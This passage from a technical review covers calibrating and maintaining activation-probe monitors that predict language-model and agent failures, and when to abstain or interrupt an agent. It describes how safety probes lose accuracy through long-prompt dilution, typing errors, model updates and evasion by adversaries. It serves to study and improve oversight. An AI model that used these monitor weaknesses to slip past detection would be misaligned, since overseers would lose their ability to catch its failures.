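so the true chance gets the lowest penalty. A monitor that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out. If only 2% of runs fail, however, a monitor that answers 2% every time scores $0.02\times0.98$, or about 0.02, without telling any two runs apart. A low Brier score is therefore impressive only in comparison with that baseline.

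Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a reliability diagram. It averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b-\text{stated}_b\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores ranking, so a monitor that always gives the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If runs rated 11% fail 19% of the time and equally many runs rated 19% fail 11% of the time, a bin from 10% to 20% shows no error. The result also depends on how the bins are chosen. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses 10 bins with equal numbers of cases, while Sarfati and colleagues use 10 bins of equal width for forecasts and 15 bins for mathematics.

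Even a perfectly calibrated monitor will show some calibration error by chance, especially in small tests. With ten bins and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average ECE would be about 0.10 in a test of 100 cases and 0.03 in a test of 1,000.

ECE's most serious weakness for early warning is that rare alarms hardly affect it. Suppose a monitor assigns a 90% chance of failure to 1% of runs, and only 30% of those runs fail. Its alarms are wrong more than twice as often as they are right, but they add just 0.006 to the ECE. If 2% of all runs fail, a monitor that always predicts zero risk has an excellent-looking ECE of 0.02.

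The Brier score and ECE can also favour different monitors. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a probe that predicts which physics questions will expose a language model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe has a slightly better Brier score than a measure based on output entropy (0.204 against 0.214), but entropy has the lower ECE. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, entropy also misses fewer of the questions that expose shortcuts (64% against 71%). The test has only 135 groups of questions, so chance may explain differences this small.

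### Turning scores into probabilities

Platt scaling converts a raw score $s$ into a probability with a two-parameter curve, which a researcher fits to cases with known outcomes:

$$p=\sigma(as+b)$$

This curve has exactly the right shape if the scores of failures and successes follow normal distributions with equal variance. With successes at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score $s$ is $e^{d's-d'^2/2}$ times as likely for a failure as for a success, and Bayes' theorem gives

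$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=d's-\frac{d'^2}{2}+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The right-hand side is a straight line in $s$, with slope $a=d'$. If the variances differ, it also contains a term in $s^2$, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ can fit both ends. The same problem arises if failures are common both when the task signal is very weak and when it is very strong.

Fitting two parameters takes little data. *LProp* (2026) calibrates failure scores for question-answering agents with 103 to 123 labelled cases per combination of model and data set. It requires a positive slope, so calibration preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC.

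Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it fits a step function that may rise with the score but never fall. Applied to the ten runs that illustrated the ROC curve, it would give the three lowest-scoring runs a 0% chance of failure, the next three 33%, the next two 50% and the top two 100%. Two runs are far too few to justify a 100% prediction, so isotonic regression needs many more labelled cases than Platt scaling. The AUROC on these runs would also rise from 0.83 to 0.90, but only because some wrongly ordered pairs would become ties.

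After rescaling, a score that ranks answers less well can be the better calibrated one. Sarfati and colleagues used 580 attempts at competition mathematics problems to test a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. Their probe ranked the answers better than any alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best. But after isotonic regression, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

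### Calibration in studies of activation probes

Most studies of failure probes report AUROC but no measure of calibration. One exception, *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), uses both ECE and the Brier score. Sarfati and colleagues and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* give the most detailed figures. The latter fits a probe to Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applies it unchanged to other benchmarks. The table compares the ECE of the probes with that of the models' stated confidence.

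| Model | Test data | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasts like those in training | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sports forecasts | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera forecasts | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasts like those in training | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasts like those in training | 0.102 | 0.255 |
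| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 0.398 | 0.045 |

All these probes predict whether an answer is right. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives the probability of failure and leaves the calibration error the same. The probes did better than stated confidence in every row except mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes that weight tokens by learned attention ranked forecasts well but were consistently overconfident, while probes that use the covariance of activations across tokens ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated.

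However, a probe can be well calibrated over a whole benchmark and still be badly wrong on some of its questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also tests a probe on multiple-choice questions, where its overall ECE is 0.030. On some questions, Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in all four orderings of the options. The model was right 4% of the time on this group, but the probe's average estimate was 67%. Without a warning, an operator is less likely to notice these confident misconceptions than other errors.

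### Correcting for a different base rate

Failures are often far more common in a probe's training data than in deployment. In the equation for Platt scaling, the base rate appears only in the last term. If the share of failures changes from $\pi_0$ in training to $\pi_1$ in use, and nothing else changes, the correct odds are

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

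Suppose a probe trained on a balanced set gives a run an 80% chance of failure, which is odds of 4 to 1. The training odds $\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)$ are 1. If 2% of runs fail in deployment, the corrected odds are $4\times0.02/0.98=0.082$, or a probability of about 7.5%. The same correction turns 95% into 28%, 98% into 50%, and 99% into 67%.

This correction requires the new base rate. A team can estimate it without labels if it knows the monitor's hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$. The share of cases that the monitor flags is $r=\pi H+(1-\pi)F$, so

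$$\pi=\frac{r-F}{H-F}$$

Zachary Lipton and colleagues developed a general version of this method in 2018, and in 2002 Marco Saerens and colleagues had published another way to estimate the new rate. If a monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 17% flags 20% of deployed cases, the formula gives a base rate of 4.8%.

But suppose the new cases raise the false-alarm rate to 20%. The monitor would then flag 20% of cases even if none failed, and the formula would still give 4.8%. Both the estimate and the correction assume that failures and successes each keep the distribution of scores they had in training. This assumption holds when a researcher balances a training set by discarding successes at random, but it is much less likely to hold when more runs fail because users have started to bring different tasks.

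The change in the model's accuracy can't fully explain the probe's calibration error on MATH-500. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* notes that the probe learned its scale on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time, and that the model was right on 94% of the MATH-500 answers. If only this rate had changed, the probe's average estimate would have risen above 73%, because right answers tend to get higher estimates and there were more of them. The ECE could then have been at most about 0.21, the difference between 73% and 94%. It was 0.398, so the scores the probe gave to right or wrong answers must have changed too. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.864 on these answers.

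### Longer inputs and typing errors

A shift in scores can make a threshold produce more false alarms without changing AUROC. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its scores are normally distributed with equal variance for successes and failures. If new conditions raise all scores by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same because failures still outscore successes as often as before, but the false-alarm rate rises to 9%. The monitor's stated odds of failure also become about six times too high, so a run with a stated risk of 30% has an actual risk of about 7%.

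Input length can cause much larger changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify prompts rather than predict failures, but they read activations in the same way. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts and tested the probes on requests buried in huge amounts of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

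| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

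Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to a plain average. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because every extra harmless token is another chance of a high score. One such probe with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum handled both problems well. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A monitor that averages activations over an agent's transcript would face the same dilution as the transcript grows.

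Small changes near the token that a probe reads can matter too. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors per message, such as a wrong neighbouring letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance, because the errors had changed the scores of malicious prompts more than those of harmless ones.

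David and colleagues traced the problem to a brief disturbance in the activations. A typing error rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, but within about ten tokens the effect fell below 15% of its initial size. They therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message, in a side branch of the computation that did not affect the model's reply, and trained the probe on the activations at that text. This reduced the loss in hit rate from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training the original probe on messages with typing errors left a loss of 3.7 points.

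New sources of data hurt the probes more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues left one data set at a time out of training and tested on it, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. The OpenVLA failure probe's performance dropped even more when the robot's camera image shook instead of being partly covered. People who want to avoid detection can also degrade such scores, and Kramár and colleagues' better probes do not prevent this.

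### Model updates and new models

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model, and companies change their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old probes on the new activations, making 2,520 comparisons. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases. Overall, probes for private information had such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

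The information usually survived fine-tuning. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly changed the direction along which the model stored the information. Duan also ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and used the results to map the new activations back onto the old ones. In a targeted test, this mapping repaired all 111 degraded probes by an AUROC-based standard.

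That standard can miss a large change in a threshold's false-alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. In 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled ten times and at least halved once. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the spread of the harmless prompts' scores had stayed the same, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would have been enough to cause that rise. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes had degraded by Duan's criteria.

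Shire and Kim repaired the threshold without new labels. They ran the harmless prompts they had used to set the original threshold through the updated model, then chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Mapping the new activations onto the old ones was less reliable. With one common type of map, the false-alarm rate still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, even though AUROC remained high.

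Resetting the threshold is harder for a failure monitor. A harmless prompt remains harmless when the model changes, but the new model may fail a task that the old one completed. A team would first have to rerun its stored tasks and grade the new results.

Moving a monitor to a different model is harder still, because corresponding components may be in different places. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared an attention measure associated with false statements in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same token, the measure's values at matching head positions were essentially uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). The mismatch makes sense because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what the network computes.

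Their monitor, LEMON, therefore does not use the numbering of the heads. It learns from the attention patterns of several models with labelled answers and can monitor a new model without further labels. Across 16 models and six data sets, it detected false statements and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content) better than earlier methods, by up to 14 AUROC points. But because each model has its own failure rate, an operator would still need labelled cases from the new model to turn LEMON's score into a reliable probability.

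### Features that the model uses

A probe might transfer better if it measured something the model uses to produce its answer, rather than something that only correlates with failure. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The model has to compare the price with each limit, and Huang and colleagues looked for the part of its activations that carries the results. They checked each candidate by copying it from one prompt into another and seeing whether the answer changed as it should.

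To predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right, the method copies the same part of its activations from that prompt into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the model now gives the new prompt's answer to those prompts too, it probably used its normal procedure on the new prompt, and the method predicts that the answer is correct.

In another task, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Huang and colleagues found the relevant activations using familiar names, then tested the method on names from another language. Its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. The AUROC of a probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607, and that of the model's output confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.767. When they reworded the sentences instead, the probe's AUROC was 0.444, worse than guessing.

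The method gave the best results in eight of ten such shifts, with an average AUROC 13.84% higher than earlier methods. Its advantage was small on general-knowledge questions, where researchers know little about how the model finds its answer. It also requires several extra runs of the model for each prediction. Huang and colleagues measured only AUROC, on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it is unknown whether the method's probabilities would stay accurate under these shifts.

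The activations they used represent steps in solving a task, not which task the model is doing. Still, the result is a reason to prefer task-signal measures shown to affect behaviour. The lexical task heads of Yang and colleagues qualify because strengthening them corrected some errors, but the directions that failed to steer OpenVLA do not.

### Checking the cases without alarms

Even a well-calibrated monitor needs regular checks, because users, tasks and models change. Many teams will review the cases that the monitor flags. These reviews show what share of the flagged cases are real failures, but not how many failures the monitor misses, so the share of failures it catches could fall sharply without anyone noticing. Reviewers also have to check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

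Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of 100,000 sessions, and reviewers find 300 failures among them. They also check a random 5% of the 98,000 unflagged sessions (4,900) and find 10 failures. Each checked session represents 20 unflagged ones, so the monitor missed about 200 failures. It therefore caught about 300 of 500, a hit rate of 60%, and the base rate of failure is about 0.5%. Because the estimate of missed failures rests on only 10 cases, its 95% interval runs from about 100 to 370, which puts the hit rate between 45% and 76%.

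Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of work by checking more of the sessions just below the threshold. Suppose 160 of the 200 missed failures are among the 8,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. Checking 25% of those and 3.2% of the other 90,000 still takes about 4,900 checks. Each failure found then counts as 4 in the high-scoring group and about 31 in the rest, and the standard error falls from 62 to 41. The low-scoring sessions still need some checks, because failures could move there if the scores shift.

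The same weighted sample can restore calibration. If the monitor's probabilities add up to 900 expected failures but the estimate from the reviews is 500, the probabilities are too high on average. When the sample contains only a few failures, it is safer to keep the slope in Platt scaling fixed and adjust $b$ until the totals agree. A larger sample can show whether the slope has changed too.

The reviews must be accurate because failures among unflagged cases are rare. If reviewers mistook one success in 1,000 for a failure, they would find about five false failures among the 4,900 sessions, half as many as the ten failures in the example. Checking every apparent failure a second time would remove many of these mistakes with little extra work.

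OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that uses activation probes as its first layer and that the company evaluates partly by auditing current internal traffic.

When an operator stops a flagged run, nobody learns whether it would have failed, which leaves another gap in the record. To keep measuring precision, the operator has to let a random share of flagged runs continue wherever a failure would do little harm.

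## When should a system abstain, and does acting on the warning help?

A system should abstain when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the harm from abstaining. Language models become more reliable when they withhold doubtful answers or pass them on. Interrupting an agent mid-run is riskier because it can spoil a run that would have succeeded. None of the experiments on abstaining or interrupting measured the task signal, and several used warning scores that don't depend on activations.

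### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a classifier that may reject a case. Suppose an error costs $C_e$, an abstention costs $C_a$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If the chance of an error is $p$, answering costs $pC_e$ on average, so the system should abstain when

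$$p\,C_e>C_a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

If a wrong answer costs \$50 to fix and a human check costs \$2, the system should refer a case to a human whenever the risk of error is above 4%.

The rule for abstaining depends on the risk of the individual task, not the average risk of all flagged tasks. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, the monitor catches 80% of failures and about 9% of its alarms are true, but the least suspicious task it flags has only a 2.2% chance of failing. That threshold is right only if a failure is about 45 times as bad as an abstention. If it is, abstaining works well despite the many false alarms. Handing over all 1,790 flagged tasks leaves 40 failures among the other 8,210, which cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%.

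Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate at each threshold. Let $R(s)$ be the share of cases that the system rejects when it tolerates a risk of up to $s$. If the operator raises $s$ slightly, the newly accepted cases each have a risk of about $s$. Adding them up gives the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly at threshold $t$:

$$E(t)=-\int_0^t s\,dR(s)$$

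For example, if 2% of cases each have about a 10% risk of error, accepting them adds errors on about 0.2% of all cases. An operator could forecast the error rate this way without grading any answers, but only if the probabilities are calibrated.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A failure monitor that overstates the risk of coding tasks and understates the risk of translations could likewise use a separate threshold for each type of task.

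### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe the performance of a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. If the system answers a set $\mathcal A$ out of $N$ cases, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$c=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{N},\qquad r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}e_i$$

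Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalized this approach, known as selective classification, in 2010. The next table shows it applied to the ten runs that illustrated the ROC curve. The system accepts the runs with the lowest warning scores first. The last two columns give the total penalty if each error adds 10 and each abstention adds 2 or 4.

| Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Cost, abstention at 2 | Cost, abstention at 4 |
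|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 18 | 36 |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 16 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 0% | 14 | 28 |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 22 | 34 |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 18 | 26 |
| 70% | 2 | 29% | 26 | 32 |
| 80% | 2 | 25% | 24 | 28 |
| 90% | 3 | 33% | 32 | 34 |
| 100% | 4 | 40% | 40 | 40 |

The policy with the lowest total penalty accepts three runs when the penalty for each abstention is 2, and six when it is 4. Lowering coverage doesn't always lower the risk. Reducing coverage from 80% to 70% removes a run that would have succeeded, so the risk rises from 25% to 29%.

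Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it summarises risk across all thresholds. For these runs the area is about 0.19, the average of the risk column. An uninformative score would average 0.40, and a perfect ranking would reach 0.11. Unlike AUROC, this area also depends on how often the model is wrong, so a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if its warning score ranks answers less well.

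### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The three safest runs in the table all succeeded, but with only three runs, the true error rate at that threshold could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold for an existing neural network so that its selective risk stays below a chosen limit with high probability.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to question answering. They grade the model's answers to a set of calibration questions and fix a list of $K$ possible thresholds in advance. For each threshold they count the accepted answers, $n$, and the wrong ones among them, $k$, and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate. They then use the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the operator's limit.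 One of their two bounds is

$$B=\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. The other, the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter.

Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration answers and six are wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound of 9.1% and Clopper–Pearson gives 3.9%. If this was one of ten candidate thresholds, the operator would also have to allow for the chance that it did well by luck. Dong and Shinnou divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of candidates, which raises the Clopper–Pearson bound to 5.1%, so the threshold would just miss a limit of 5%. Their proof includes this correction, but their printed algorithm leaves it out and takes its candidates from the calibration scores, so a team that copied the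 algorithm would not get the stated guarantee.

The conformal thresholds in *SAFE* limit the share of successful runs that raise a false alarm. In question answering, split conformal prediction usually produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Neither method limits the share of wrong answers when a system delivers a single answer to each question.

All these guarantees assume calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning shuffling the two groups together wouldn't change the statistics. New users, harder questions or an updated model can break this assumption. The limit on wrong answers is especially fragile because it also depends on the base rate of failure. If the share of failures in the 10,000-task example rose from 2% to 30% while failures and successes kept their score distributions, the false-alarm rate would stay at 17%, but the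 error rate among accepted tasks would rise from 0.5% to 9%.

Dong and Shinnou discuss scores computed from a model's outputs, such as the disagreement between sampled answers, but their method could use any score, including the output of a failure probe or a measure of task-signal strength. With a useless score, the method would usually find no acceptable threshold. It could still find one if the model's overall error rate was already below the limit, so a guarantee would not show that the score was useful.

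### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

When a model reasons at length, abstaining early saves the computation needed to finish a bad answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network to estimate, from the final layer's activations at every token, the chance that the answer will be right. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $r_\perp$, the value of whatever happens instead, such as referral to a person. The model stops as soon as the estimate falls below $r_\perp$. This applies Chow's rule at every token, with a loss of 1 for an error and $1-r_\perp$ for an abstention.

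If the estimates are exact, this policy is never worse than always answering, but it can stop too soon because it leaves out the value of waiting for more information. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.4 and an attempt has a 30% chance of success. The next step is equally likely to ruin the attempt or raise that chance to 60%. Stopping now yields 0.4, while taking the step and stopping only if it goes badly yields $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.5$. Davidov and colleagues account for this when they compare their rule with methods that decide at one fixed token. They prove that their rule is at least as good if poor attempts don't recover before that token.

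Tests of the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, used thresholds that made the models abstain on 90% of them. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of all the problems but 64% of those it answered. The best competing method that decided from the question alone reached 34%, and the best that decided at the 100th token reached 33%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 69% and 75% for the best competing methods of each kind. On easy school problems, where both models were right almost 90% of the time, abstaining on a tenth raised accuracy to 92%.

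Because the rule decides later, it saves fewer tokens than deciding from the question alone (63% to 86% as many at an abstention rate of 10%). None of the comparison methods assessed a finished answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost by stopping early.

The estimates also transferred well between the two sets of problems. A probe trained on the school problems did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. On new data, the share of abstentions stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of its target on average. This makes the workload predictable but doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. An operator would need calibrated estimates to set $r_\perp$ directly from the value of a human check, and Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates could be better calibrated.

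### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". Such a model is hard to compare with an external threshold, because the two usually abstain at different rates. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right looks more reliable than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its safest 5%.

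Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compare methods at the same coverage. They also separate two ways of reducing errors, which are to answer better and to choose better which answers to withhold. If $r_0$ is the error rate before any change, then

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

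Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld answers that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects five of those answers and withholds 30 others, 24 of which would have been wrong. It now makes 11 errors in 70 answers, or about 16%, and the formula gives the same figure.

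TruthRL is a training method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions. It abstained on the right questions 84.3% of the time, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 84.6% without any training. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's advantage over a good external score therefore came from better answers, with a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of about 5 points.

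Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, then added an external threshold. The table shows average error rates at the coverage of each of three abstention-trained models.

| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to abstain | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model with probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy-trained model with semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
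| Accuracy-trained model with probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

The probe method's lead over TruthRL is small and comes from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the probe method's error rate was slightly higher than TruthRL's on average. The probe method's clearest advantage is that an operator can change coverage by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

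The probe requires access to the model's activations, while semantic entropy requires only sampled text. The two performed about equally well on the original models. Training for accuracy often weakened the output-based scores, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe refitted after training stayed comparatively stable. All the tests used short factual questions, so they provide little evidence about agents.

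### Other models, second attempts and second monitors

A system that abstains can hand the case to another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their question-only probes to route each problem to one of several models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost. They found that the probes' reliability limited the results more than the routing policy did.

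Such savings are possible even if one model is better at everything, because cheap models can handle the easy questions. Raising accuracy is harder, because it requires another model that succeeds where the first one fails and a way to know this in advance. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined this for seven models that each attempted 500 software issues. The best model solved 76.8%, while at least one of the seven solved 86.8%. Always choosing a model that solves the issue, where one exists, would therefore add ten points to the best model's score, but a router trained on other issues added only 0.4 points (95% interval −1.8 to 2.9).

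Luck explains much of the gap. Suppose model A solves every issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds on 88% of issues, although A is always the better choice and two attempts by A would succeed on 91%. When Shi and Assunção gave every failed issue to one fixed second model, the success rate rose by 6.9 points. This gain came from having a second attempt, and it assumed a perfect detector of failures. None of the seven models solved 45% of the failed issues, so there was no better model to switch to for those.

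Running the same model again helps only if the first run failed by chance. In a separate data set, where two older Llama models attempted each issue at least four times, chance variation between runs accounted for 42% of the differences in outcome, so retries have real potential. But monitors tend to flag failures that a retry is unlikely to fix. If a model solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, a monitor that detects only difficulty will flag failures on hard issues, where a retry works 10% of the time, and miss failures on easy issues, where it works 90% of the time. Shi and Assunção's monitors, which used the text of the run rather than activations, added no measurable predictive power beyond the issue's difficulty and the model's identity.

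*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising runs, cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But Shi and Assunção report that restarting from scratch when the system raised an alarm increased the success rate by only 0.2 points.

A less disruptive response is to check each alarm with a second monitor. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues proposed using activation probes as a low-compute filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor requiring more compute. In the 10,000-task example, the second monitor would examine about 1,790 tasks. If it had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors were independent, it would confirm 128 of the 160 true alarms and about 270 of the 1,630 false ones. Precision would rise from 9% to 32%, but the share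 of failures caught would fall from 80% to 64%. The gain in precision would be smaller if both monitors erred on the same difficult tasks.

### Interrupting an agent

Interruption has the weakest record of all these responses. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran three agents on the same tasks with and without it. Let $\pi$ be the share of tasks that an agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that interruption turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

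$$\Delta=\pi r-(1-\pi)d$$

which is positive only if

$$\pi>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

If interruptions spoil successes as often as they rescue failures ($d=r$), they help only an agent that fails more than half its tasks.

The alarms came from a critic, a small language model trained to predict whether a run would fail from its text, without reading the agents' activations. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from tasks it had not seen in training. When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each response with raw and with calibrated probabilities. The benchmarks were HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (research tasks with tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores).

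| Benchmark | Agent | Success without interruption | Success with interruption, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
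| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. With every variant, MiniMax lost at least 26 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA, although the paper's abstract gives 26 points as the largest loss. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it fails about 94% of tasks by itself. That gain came from the best of four variants and is close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

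Many interruptions hit agents that already had the right answer. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic's interruption then led it to search, the search triggered more interruptions, and it ran out of steps before answering. MiniMax gave no answer on 3.3% of HotPotQA tasks without interruptions and on 46.1% when interrupted. Interruptions sometimes helped. In one case, Qwen guessed that a presenter was best known for *Saturday Night Live*, and the warnings led it to look him up and find the correct programme, *The Late Late Show*.

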